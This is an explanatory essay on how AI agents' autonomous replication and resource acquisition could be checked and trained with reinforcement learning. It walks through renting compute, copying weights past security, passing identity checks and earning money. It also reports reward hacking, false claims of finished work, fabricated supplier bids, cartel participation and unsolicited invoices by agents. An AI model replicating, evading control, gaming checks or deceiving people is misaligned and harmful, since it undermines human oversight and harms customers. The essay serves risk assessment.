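# Autonomous replication and resource acquisition as checkable, trainable tasks for AI agents

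## What are autonomous replication and resource acquisition, and what makes a task checkable?

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to set up working copies of itself on new computers without human help. Resource acquisition is the ability to obtain what those copies need to run, mainly money, accounts and computing power. Researchers usually study the two together because a system with both could keep operating after its developer wanted it switched off. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists replication among the capabilities relevant to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI counts loss of control among four systemic risks that need assessing and mitigating, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence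 for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026).

How soon models become good at any of this depends partly on how easily they can learn it. Many people argue that models learn a task best when a computer program can mark the result right or wrong. Much of replication looks like that sort of task.

### Agents, weights and training

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that carries out a task over many steps. The program that connects the model to the tools is called the scaffold. Early scaffolds were simple. They sent the model a goal and a list of available actions, ran the command the model wrote, added the result to the end of the text and sent everything back for the next step. Later work has kept this loop. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve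 self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), which tested thirty models, each model plans, acts through a command line and reads the result until the task is over.

The model itself is a set of numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. The weights are stored in ordinary files, which total hundreds of gigabytes for a large model. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish these files for anyone to download, while other developers restrict access to theirs. For an AI, "copying itself" means copying the weights and the much smaller scaffold.

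Language models first learn by imitation, predicting the next word of text written mostly by people. Reinforcement learning works differently, as Helen Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. The model tries to solve a problem, usually many times, and training adjusts its weights to make the successful kind of attempt more likely. This requires a way to judge which attempts succeeded. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an attempt succeeds if it passes an objective test, such as whether a proof is correct. The program that applies the test is called a checker, and the resettable setting that holds the task, the tools and the checker is called an environment.

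### What counts as replication

The usual definition dates from 2023. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, were writing for the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC Evals), which has since become the independent organisation METR. They call a system capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

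- make money, for instance by freelancing or by cybercrime
- turn money or other resources into more computing power
- install its own weights and scaffold on new systems, and improve them
- notice when a strategy is failing and try something else

One item that many readers would expect is missing. The definition does not require the system to steal its own weights or otherwise break out of its developer's control. Kinniment and colleagues left that out on purpose. They wanted a threshold that would still mean something after a leak or a theft, when the weights are already loose and whoever has them may be training the model further. (With an open-weight model there was never anything to steal.)

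The threshold mattered to the team because it is very hard to estimate an upper limit on the harm a system could do after crossing it. The estimate has to cover thousands or millions of copies running for years, some of which spend their earnings on more copies or on training better successors. The agents the team built that year from GPT-4 and Claude were far from this threshold.

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a later set of tests, has four components: obtaining the model's weights, replicating onto new computers, obtaining resources, and persistence, which means keeping access to those computers and staying out of human control for extended periods. Unlike the 2023 list, it includes theft of weights and treats persistence as a separate component. People who disagree about whether models "can replicate" may be using different lists.

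Headlines tend to conflate copying a file, running a working copy, and sustaining copies against opposition, so it also helps to check which of the three a claim refers to.

Copying the weights only creates a file that sits on a disk and does nothing, but even this may be difficult to do unnoticed. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts point out that hundreds of gigabytes crossing a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic.

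Running a working copy takes a machine with the right chips and enough memory, software that loads the weights, and a scaffold connected to the loaded model. Models have done this in tests. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) describes an experiment by the American group Palisade Research in which models broke into computers, copied themselves onto them and used the copies to attack more machines. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding, released in October 2026, that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from end to end, though in simplified tests that left out some security steps.

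To keep its copies running, an agent must pay rent and cope with cloud providers that close accounts, owners who wipe infected machines, and investigators who learn from each attempt. Having many copies helps, because shutting down one computer achieves little if working copies already exist elsewhere, as Palisade's researchers warn. But it helps only while new copies appear faster than defenders find the old ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's main conclusion was that those agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected that robustness to grow substantially within months. Anthropic has since warned that small models may be months away from replicating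 on small devices, and that such a replicator would be challenging to shut down, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

### Doing a task and checking it

Suppose an agent has to rent a server and get it to answer requests. It must find a provider, open an account, pay, choose a machine, install software and fix whatever goes wrong, which can take hours. A program can then check the outcome in about a second by sending the server a request and testing whether it answers.

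Now suppose the task is to draft a fair clause for a fishing treaty. Two diplomats could read the draft in five minutes and never agree on whether it is fair. No program could settle the disagreement, even on a faster computer, because nobody has written down exactly what the program should test for. A comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives the example of choosing the fridge that is best for you by your own long-term values, which is also hard to check because there is no precise problem to verify an answer against.

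A task can also have a good standard for success that takes too much time or effort to apply. AI researcher Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"). Anyone can propose it in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. For a task to be checkable, then, a program must be able to inspect the end state (the condition of the world that counts as success) and return the right verdict with little time or effort.

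Wei observes that work done in advance can also make a task much easier to check. An answer key makes a competition math problem trivial to mark, and good test cases do the same for a programming problem. People who build replication tests routinely do this kind of work. If they simulate the cloud provider themselves, they know exactly which account should exist at the end and what should be running on it.

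Wei's main claim, which he calls verifier's law, is that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely matches the solution's real quality, and the checker can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them.

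The rented-server task satisfies most of these properties. People agree on what "it answers" means, the check is quick, and a developer with enough machines can run thousands of checks in parallel. The task is weaker on ranking because one attempt yields only a pass or fail, though Wei notes that averaging many such results gives a graded score. How closely the result tracks real quality depends on how carefully someone wrote the checker. If the server is supposed to run a copy of a language model, for example, a ten-line program that returns canned replies would pass a check that only tests whether the server answers. The treaty clause fails the first property, so the other four hardly matter.

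Part of Wei's case is that most benchmarks researchers have proposed are easy to verify, and AI has so far solved them. This record supports the claim that AI learns to solve checkable tasks, but it is much weaker evidence that AI learns uncheckable ones more slowly. As Wei himself says, a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so the record contains very few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. His stronger argument is the mechanism he proposes, in which quick, reliable verdicts allow a great many training steps, each with a lot of information in it.

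"Law" and "proportional" are also too strong for something nobody has measured on a scale. Another version of the essay, on the same page as Wei's *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, uses "rule" instead. It adds that the rule does not predict how long AI would take to solve a given problem, which limits its use for forecasting.

In his short essay *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reaches much the same view by asking how far a model can practise a task. The environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. Resettability is the useful addition for replication, because a simulated cloud provider can be reset on command, but a real provider that has banned an account can't, nor can a security team that has seen the trick before. Karpathy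 argues that skills a model can't practise in this way have to come from imitation or from generalisation, which he treats as a matter of hope.

### From checkable to trainable

Put Wei's rule next to the definition of ARA and a worrying argument more or less assembles itself:

1. The steps of replication and resource acquisition have clear end states.
2. Clear end states make good training signals.
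3. So these skills are easy to train, whether or not anybody sets out to train them.

Each link can fail.

Some claims about end states can't be checked by inspecting the machine. A snapshot can show that the server answers, but not that the copy will stay out of reach of the people looking for it, because that depends on what those people do next. Checking every step separately also doesn't establish that a model can complete the whole task. The AI Security Institute treats failure on its component tasks as evidence that a model probably cannot replicate, but it explicitly does not treat success on all of them as proof that a model can.

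A task with a clear end state may also provide a poor training signal. If every attempt fails, the checker returns the same result each time and the model has nothing to learn from, which is why Wei recommends using imitation to get the first few successes. The model may instead learn to pass the checker without doing what the task was meant to require, which is called reward hacking. The server with canned replies would be an example. METR found that current agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest evaluation tasks, often flagrantly (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*).

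The conclusion combines two different routes, deliberate training and accidental training. Deliberate training requires someone who has a reason to build the environments and the computing power to use them. Accidental training requires transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. There was a hint of transfer as early as 2023. OpenAI had fine-tuned the released version of GPT-4 to be more helpful and harmless, not to teach it to replicate, yet it completed three more of the twelve ARA tasks than a pre-release version did. Kinniment and colleagues offer this only as a possible example, and they are right to be cautious, because the difference was only three tasks and each agent had one run at each task.

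Even if every link holds, the chain is primarily about capability, which is what a model can do when somebody asks it or trains it to. Propensity is what a model tends to do unasked. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on power-seeking in AI agents, treats loss of control as requiring both, and lists replication as a capability and power-seeking as a propensity. A model could pass every existing replication test and never copy itself without an instruction. That would be only partly reassuring because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a person could give the instruction.

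In practice, it is hard to measure a model's ability without its inclination affecting the result. The 2023 team wanted to test only ability, so when a model refused a task, a human overseer rewrote the refusal as a willingness to make a plan and let the model continue. The AI Security Institute saw models notice that they were in a simulation and then decline to continue, or skip subtasks that seemed ethically dubious. A low score from such runs may reflect reluctance as much as inability. Training may also make the two harder to separate. 80,000 Hours argues that developers reinforce models for pursuing a solution by whatever means they can find. If so, practice that makes an agent better at acquiring computing power might also make it more willing to take some.

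## How does a checkable end state become a training signal?

Take the task of renting a server and getting it to answer requests. One step of reinforcement learning on it looks like this:

1. The training program starts G fresh copies of the environment (sixteen, say) and runs the same version of the model in each.
2. When an attempt ends, the checker inspects the end state and returns a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
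3. The program works out the group's average reward and compares each attempt with it.
4. The program adjusts the weights, so that the model becomes slightly more likely to write what it wrote in the above-average attempts and slightly less likely to write what it wrote in the rest.

Training then repeats this process on other tasks for hundreds of steps. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) trained a model on puzzles that came with a checker but no worked answers. This is possible because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one, as with Sudoku.

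The comparison with the average has a standard form. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives it as part of a widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

In practice, the program adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose four of the sixteen attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one attempt passes, it gets about +3.9 and the failures about −0.3 each, so a success counts for more when it is rarer. The algorithm also limits how far one update can move the model, so a single lucky run can't change it much.

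Some developers subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. Tencent's *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes training a model to operate desktop software, omits the division because when nearly every attempt has the same result, the standard deviation is very small and dividing by it makes updates unstable.

The advantage is calculated for the whole attempt and applied equally to every action in it. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) points out that this can reinforce pointless steps that happened to be in a successful attempt, and suppress useful steps in an attempt that went wrong later. These errors tend to cancel over many attempts, since useful steps turn up more often in the successful ones, which is one reason the method needs so many.

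### Groups that teach nothing

If all sixteen attempts fail, or all sixteen pass, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0. The program then uses compute on sixteen attempts that provide no basis for changing the model. Developers discard such groups. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), a report on a model from the company Prime Intellect, describes doing this and also sorting problems into easy, normal and hard pools during training, to keep the model working on problems it sometimes gets right.

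How often is a group useful? If the model passes with probability p and the attempts are independent, all G of them pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each attempt passes with probability p = 0.01 and there are G = 16 attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.99^16, or about 85%, and the chance that all pass is negligible. The chance of a mix of passes and failures is therefore about 15%.

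| Success rate of one attempt | Share of 16-attempt groups that are useful |
|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 0 |

A task that the model passes once in a hundred tries is trainable, but each useful group takes a little over a hundred attempts. The formula is symmetrical, so a task that the model passes 99 times in a hundred takes just as many. A bigger group is more likely to be useful, but it requires proportionately more attempts. If the success rate is exactly zero, no group of any size will be useful.

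Replication takes several steps, and the chance of completing them all falls quickly as the number of steps grows. An agent that succeeds at each of five steps 60% of the time completes all five about 8% of the time (0.6^5), assuming the steps are independent and it gets one try at each. With ten steps, it succeeds 0.6% of the time, and about 9% of groups of sixteen attempts would contain at least one success. With twenty steps, about one group in 1,700 would.

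Measured success on a chain of tasks can be lower than the product of the step scores. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked school maths problems so that each answer fed into the next question. Their small model solved 83% of single problems, which predicts 69% success on chains of two and 57% on chains of three, but it achieved only 35% and 20%. They attribute the gap to skills that single problems don't exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate values. But an agent at a command line usually sees an error message when a step fails, and can try again. Multiplying step scores may therefore underestimate or overestimate an agent's success, and you can't tell which from the step scores alone.

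When successes are too rare to learn from, one remedy is to start with easier versions of the task. Motwani and colleagues found that training only on five-step chains of problems didn't improve the model's performance on long chains, because it succeeded too rarely. Training on single problems first, then on chains of two, three and so on, raised five-step success from 3.57% to 9.82%. Each stage made success at the next more common. For example, training on chains of up to three problems more than doubled success on chains of four.

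Training can also reward intermediate steps. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on command-line tasks that can take more than 300 actions. Their first run, which used pass/fail rewards, raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 43.8% to 47.2%. This remained below the 49.4% scored by a version trained by imitation. For a later run, they had each checker report the results of its individual tests and rewarded the model for the number it passed. That run reached 64.0%.

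The later run also started from the imitation-trained version and used different tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the finer reward. The finer reward did address a real problem, because on many tasks the model almost never finished everything, and a pass/fail reward gives zero for half the work, the same as for none.

### Five conditions

A task suits this kind of training to the extent that:

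- a program can check the outcome without a person's help
- the environment can go back to its starting state
- the model's success rate is above zero
- attempts are cheap and short
- the check matches what the task was meant to require

Karpathy's three requirements (resettable, efficient, rewardable) are similar, but they leave out the success rate. That rate depends on the model as much as on the task, so a task that can't be used to train one model can work well for training its successor.

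*UI-Mate* says that an automatic checker must, at a minimum, return 0 on the starting state and 1 on the finished one. A checker that looks for a running server breaks this rule if the environment happens to start with one. Tencent's team also alters a finished state so that it looks right but isn't, to see whether the checker wrongly accepts it, and builds a legitimate solution that differs from the expected one, to see whether the checker wrongly rejects it. For the server task, a program with canned replies would be a good way to test for wrong acceptance.

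Resetting environments and controlling costs are mostly engineering problems. For coding problems, Senghaas and colleagues ran more than 4,000 isolated machines at once, and a new one started in under ten seconds. Building the tasks is also getting cheaper, because language models now do much of it. In work by He and colleagues, a model wrote puzzle generators and their checkers, of which 418 survived filtering. The cost of running the attempts is harder to reduce. In *T1*, a single batch used hundreds of machine-hours.

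Training most often goes wrong unnoticed when the check doesn't match the task. Tan ran into a pure case of reward hacking while training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves mathematically that a program meets its written specification. Average reward on held-out problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum.

Tan then read some of the programs. In one task the specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned zero. Another specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. The verifier was right to accept both programs because they met their specifications, but the specifications didn't capture what their writers meant. Tan moved to a larger collection and filtered out the tasks with weak, leaky or trivial specifications, which removed about half of it. He also let the model see the verifier's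 error messages and try again. The pass rate on the filtered tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, a smaller but much more believable gain than before.

A model can learn to exploit a check without any intent to cheat, because the algorithm reinforces whatever passes, whether or not the task's writer intended it. Partial credit creates more ways to earn reward without completing the task. Tan gave a tenth of the full reward to programs that compiled but failed verification, and the model drifted toward programs that did little except compile. Yang and colleagues found in earlier experiments that rewarding the number of tests passed could make a model prolong its attempts to pass more of them. They tried to remove exploitable tasks before training and monitored the length of attempts during it.

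### A test is also a training environment

A capability test for agents has the same parts as a training environment. Senghaas and colleagues use the same code for both: the same program runs the attempts and scores them, and the only difference is whether anything then changes the weights. They publish their environments in an open registry, from which anyone can load one into a training run without modifying it. Yang and colleagues worked in the other direction, converting more than 14,000 existing tasks into the layout of the benchmark they meant to be judged on. (The tasks themselves did not overlap with the benchmark's.)

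Anyone who builds an automatically scored test of replication has therefore built most of what is required to train a model to replicate. They still need computing power, enough varied tasks that the model doesn't just memorise a handful, and a model that sometimes succeeds.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

That last requirement suggests that training may never add a new ability, if it can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally.

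*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued for roughly this view. It compared models before and after training using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the untrained "base" models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Reinforcement learning, as then practised, did not extend the range of problems a model could solve, though training it to imitate a stronger model did.

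This is plausible because an attempt that never occurs can never earn a reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states formally that standard training cannot reach outputs that start with zero probability. But almost nothing a language model could write has a probability of exactly zero. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. "Can solve" therefore has to mean "can solve within a given number of attempts", and much of the dispute depends on which number is chosen.

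Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that pass@k at large k is biased against training. Suppose a model passes a problem once in eight attempts. If its true success rate is about one in eight, its chance of passing at least once in 256 attempts is already practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it can narrow the range of approaches the model tries, which makes it fail other problems.

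When they followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times out of 256, some became solvable during ordinary training, though a larger number of others dropped out. Training only on problems with no observed successes lifted the model above its base on difficult benchmarks, even at 256 attempts. (This is possible because their setup scores a failure as −1 instead of comparing it with the group, so a run of failures still pushes the model away from what it has been trying.)

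Nearly all of that evidence concerns maths problems answered in one go. Yue and colleagues suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit, and later evidence from such settings mostly suggests that training can add new abilities, though some of it is weak. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool and gave it 64 attempts at each. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, it solved 81 out of 100, against 77 for the base model, gaining five and losing one. On maths problems, which were not part of the training, it gained three and lost three, so a difference of four is not far above noise. The comparison with imitation training is stronger evidence. After both models practised on the same 200 problems, the reinforcement-trained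 model solved nine of the two-stage questions that the imitation-trained model missed, while the reverse happened only once.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a steadier advantage for trained models, which stayed ahead on four interactive benchmarks as the number of attempts grew. Yet when the researchers placed both the trained and base models in the same situation, the trained model chose the better next action less than half the time (47% on a coding task, 43% on a navigation puzzle). After the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose the better action about two-thirds of the time, and on the coding task it then succeeded in 39% of cases, compared with 23% for the base model. The trained models' advantage shrank when few turns were allowed, and on some tasks it reversed.

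So the training had taught recovery and persistence more than it had taught better moves. This helps reconcile the two camps, because the base model might well have taken each action but would very rarely have put the whole sequence together. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training creates new abilities by combining sub-tasks the model can already solve. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the other side, concluding that training changes what a model outputs without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. But arithmetic errors are very different from a long job at a command line. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that training sharpens what a model already does well and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. That seems about right, though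 most of these experiments used small models, of 32 billion parameters or fewer.

The sceptical view is only partly reassuring about replication. Pass@k treats failed attempts as harmless and assumes that a checker will pick out the one that worked. An agent using real money and real accounts can't rely on either assumption, so reliability is a large part of what it would need. Raising the success rate of each of five steps from 60% to 95% raises the success rate of the whole chain from 8% to 77%, even if the model could already do every step. The sceptics' limit would matter at a step the model almost never completes. More practice of the same kind is close to useless there, and somebody has to supply demonstrations or an easier version of the step.

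### Very long tasks

Keeping copies running for weeks would be a far longer task for an agent than any of these. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found throughout that a single verdict at the end becomes less informative as the number of steps grows, so researchers create signals for the steps in between.

Half the problem is the amount of machine time training needs. If one attempt takes ten hours, a group of sixteen takes 160 machine-hours. At a 1% success rate, only 15% of groups are useful, so each useful group takes more than a thousand machine-hours. A large company could supply that, but it is a lot for one small adjustment to the weights. Simulating the passage of time would reduce the hours spent waiting, but not the hours spent on work that takes thousands of actions.

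Training on shorter tasks has so far carried over to longer ones to some degree. The reinforcement learning in *T1* added 14.6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, whose tasks take much longer, it raised the average score from 23.6 to 27.9 out of 100. The gains aren't strictly comparable because only the second benchmark gives partial credit, but the longer tasks remained hard.

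*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) notes that failed attempts at long tasks often contain finished pieces of work. Rewarding those pieces lets the model learn before it can complete the whole task. But someone has to decide which pieces count, which adds work to tasks that are already expensive to build and validate. Chen, Wang and Qu warn that if training and testing share the same assumptions about what counts as progress, they will also share the same errors. A model that has learned to reach milestones will then score well on a test that measures milestones, whether or not it could finish the job.

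## Which steps of replication can a program check, and how well?

Replication has several milestones. An agent needs a computer, its weights, a working copy of itself and money to rent the computer, and at some point it will probably have to prove its identity to a bank or cloud provider. A program can check the end state of each milestone. But passing the check is much better evidence of the real skill for some milestones than for others, mainly because some end states depend only on computers and others depend on what people do.

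### Renting a computer

At the end of this step, the agent has an open account with a cloud provider and can log in to a running machine powerful enough for the model. In one AI Security Institute test, the agent signs up for an account with Amazon's cloud service, which involves simulated email and text-message verification.

A simulated provider is essentially a website with a database behind it. When the agent signs up for an account or orders a machine, the site records it in the database. The checker only has to query the database to see whether there is a verified account, the payment went through, and the machine has enough memory. An attempt should take minutes and cost little beyond the computing needed to run the agent.

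A simulated provider gives a clean signal because its author included only what they could write down. Real providers have fraud-detection software with secret rules and staff who look into odd accounts. They also run out of chips, and may close an account days after approving it. A simulated payment processor has the same limitation. It accepts a payment if the card number and amount are right, while a real one may hold the money for a week or reverse the payment when a customer complains. The author can add such obstacles, but has to guess how they work.

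So a high score shows that the agent can complete a predictable sign-up process. That takes skill, but less than renting a computer from a company that may not want the agent as a customer.

An agent could also pass without even the smaller skill. If the simulated inbox and the provider's database are on the agent's own machine, it may be able to read the verification code from a file or edit the database directly. Running them on a separate machine prevents this. The AI Security Institute also saw some models report that they had completed a task when they had taken no action. Such a report would pass a checker that reads the agent's final message, but not one that reads the database.

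### Obtaining the weights

This step ends with a full copy of the model's files on a computer the agent controls. The checker calculates a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the files' contents, and compares it with the original's. If even one number in the weights differs, the fingerprints won't match. As long as the agent can't alter the original fingerprint, a false pass is practically impossible.

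Copying 500 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over an hour. A test can use a much smaller model and finish in seconds, because the check works the same way for both sizes.

A matching fingerprint is nearly conclusive evidence that an agent copied a model's weights, but rather weak evidence that it could steal them from a real company. The same check covers both downloading an open-weight model and stealing any other model's weights from a guarded network, which are very different skills. The AI Security Institute's version of the task asks the agent to move weights to another server past security measures of varying strength. The fingerprint will be the same whether the agent went unnoticed or set off every alarm. A checker could also read the alarms, but nobody in the simulation reacts to them, whereas a real company that noticed the copying could cut the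 connection partway through.

### Starting a working copy

In this step, the agent must load the weights on a second machine and connect them to a scaffold so that the copy can carry out tasks. A lab can test this on its own machines without simulating anything, because the software that loads the weights behaves much the same there as it would elsewhere.

Asking new questions would expose a server with canned replies, but the agent could still pass by setting up a relay that forwards each question to the original model and returns its answer. To rule this out, the checker can first disconnect the second machine from the network, then compare its answers with the original's. The checker can also give the copy a job to do. The AI Security Institute's "recursive replication" task uses about the most demanding job available, since the copy must be able to do the same task in turn.

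Each attempt costs more than in the previous steps because a large model occupies several expensive chips while it loads and runs. A small stand-in model costs less, but the agent then gets no practice at problems that come with size, such as splitting a model across several chips. A pass also shows only that the step had succeeded at the time of the check.

### Passing an identity check

"Know your customer" (KYC) rules require banks and many payment companies to establish who their customers are. The end state is simple to check because it is a single field in the company's records, either verified or not verified. An attempt against a simulated verifier takes minutes, and resetting the simulation is trivial.

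Even so, the check measures this skill poorly, because the score depends as much on the quality of the verifier as on the agent. An AI agent has no legal identity of its own, so it can pass as a person only if the verifier makes a mistake. In the other steps, a false pass is a defect in the checker, but in this step, causing one is the skill under test.

In the AI Security Institute's task, the agent had to get a made-up person past what the institute calls a simple know-your-customer (KYC) system. Every model failed in the first published results, though the institute expected better image generation to change that. Passing shows only that a model can get past that particular program. Training against the program would teach the model its weaknesses, which may not be shared by a bank that uses different software and has staff review doubtful cases.

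An agent can also reach the end state without any skill if a person opens the account for it. The institute limits its claim of a barrier to agents "without human enablers". In the experiments below in which agents had real money, the researchers supplied the bank accounts.

### Earning money in a simulation

Acquiring money seems to be the easiest step to check, because a program can compare the agent's balance before and after, but there are difficulties, starting with deciding what to count.

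The best-known test is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run businesses. *Vending-Bench* gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with a fee of $2 a day. The agent looks for wholesalers, emails them orders, sets prices and directs a second agent to restock the machine. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies. A formula calculates customers' purchases using each product's reference price, base level of sales and price elasticity (how sharply sales fall as the price rises). The program adjusts sales for the weekday, season, weather and variety of products, then adds random noise.

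The score was net worth, which included unsold stock at its wholesale price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, well above the $844 of the one human who tried the task, but its worst run ended at $476 without a sale. In its shortest run, it mistook orders in transit for delivered ones, declared the business closed and, when it was still charged the daily fee, tried to contact the FBI. In its best run, it kept ordering new products when it already had stock in storage, which left much of its net worth in unsold goods. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one finished with more cash than the $500 it started with.

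Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores agents only on their bank balance after a simulated year. It adds suppliers who overcharge or go out of business, late deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, and the record has risen by about $822 a month. According to Epoch AI's summary page for the benchmark, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times the leader's average.

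One advantage of a balance over pass or fail as a training signal is that sixteen runs will almost never end on the same figure, so there is nearly always a difference to train on. But a simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models write), so sixteen runs would produce about 1 to 1.6 billion tokens and only sixteen scores. Because each run gets a single score, a good supplier found in March gets the same credit as a bad price set in June.

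Luck is easier to deal with, at least in a simulation. There, unlike in a real market, a developer could give all sixteen runs the same weather and random noise, so that the differences came mostly from the agent's choices.

A high balance may also be due more to generous simulated customers than to the agent's skill. Running a simple program in the same environment can help test this. *AutoVend* (2026) did so with a network of vending machines in which each restock requires a paid visit, and four of the five agents it tested did worse than a rule-based stock-control program.

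A bank balance also doesn't show how the agent made the money, so a program that checks only the balance can't distinguish a wrongly withheld refund from a legitimate saving. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached its $11,182 while making up supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

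Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price-fixing cartels than earlier models and generally behaved better, but earned less. It is missing from the leaderboard's current top ten, which includes its predecessors 4.6 and 4.7. These models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that honesty cost Opus 4.8 money. Still, training on the balance alone would have favoured its predecessors. A developer could subtract a penalty for misconduct, but then someone or some program would have to recognise misconduct in thousands of emails, and the balance was an attractive measure because it avoided such judgements.

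Another way to measure earning is to put prices on tasks that already have good checks. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a set of more than 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork, for which clients had paid over $1 million in total. For programming jobs, the checker runs tests that experienced engineers verified three times. For management tasks, the model chooses among technical proposals, and the checker compares its choice with the original manager's, so a lucky guess can pass. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the programming jobs and 44.9% of the management tasks, and the tasks it passed were worth about $403,000 in total. Several generations of models have been released since then.

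The dollar figure is the sum of the prices of the tasks the model passed, and no one actually paid it. The test leaves out finding a client, winning the job against other bidders, agreeing on what the client wants and getting paid. It gives a much cleaner signal than running a shop does, but it measures only programming.

### Earning money from real customers

In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with Andon Labs staff restocking the shelves, and lost money. Anthropic reports that the model ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and sold metal cubes at a loss. Employees also talked it into giving discounts, which it resumed days after announcing it would stop.

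Anthropic suggested that rewarding sound business decisions through reinforcement learning might eventually help. This would give the model feedback long before the final balance was known, but someone would have to judge which decisions were sound.

The second phase used newer models, better tools and a rule that the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. People still stocked the shelves, approved purchases and got the agents out of trouble. A program that checked only the accounts would not have detected two legal problems. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee pointed this out. The agent running the shop also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

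These customers were also unusual because they worked in the building, knew about the shop and enjoyed using it. Most businesses have to find their customers, and agents have so far been very bad at this.

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They earned no revenue apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself, and their businesses attracted 11 genuine visitors. Qwen 3.8 and Grok 4.5 sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work nobody had ordered, and the researchers cancelled those invoices.

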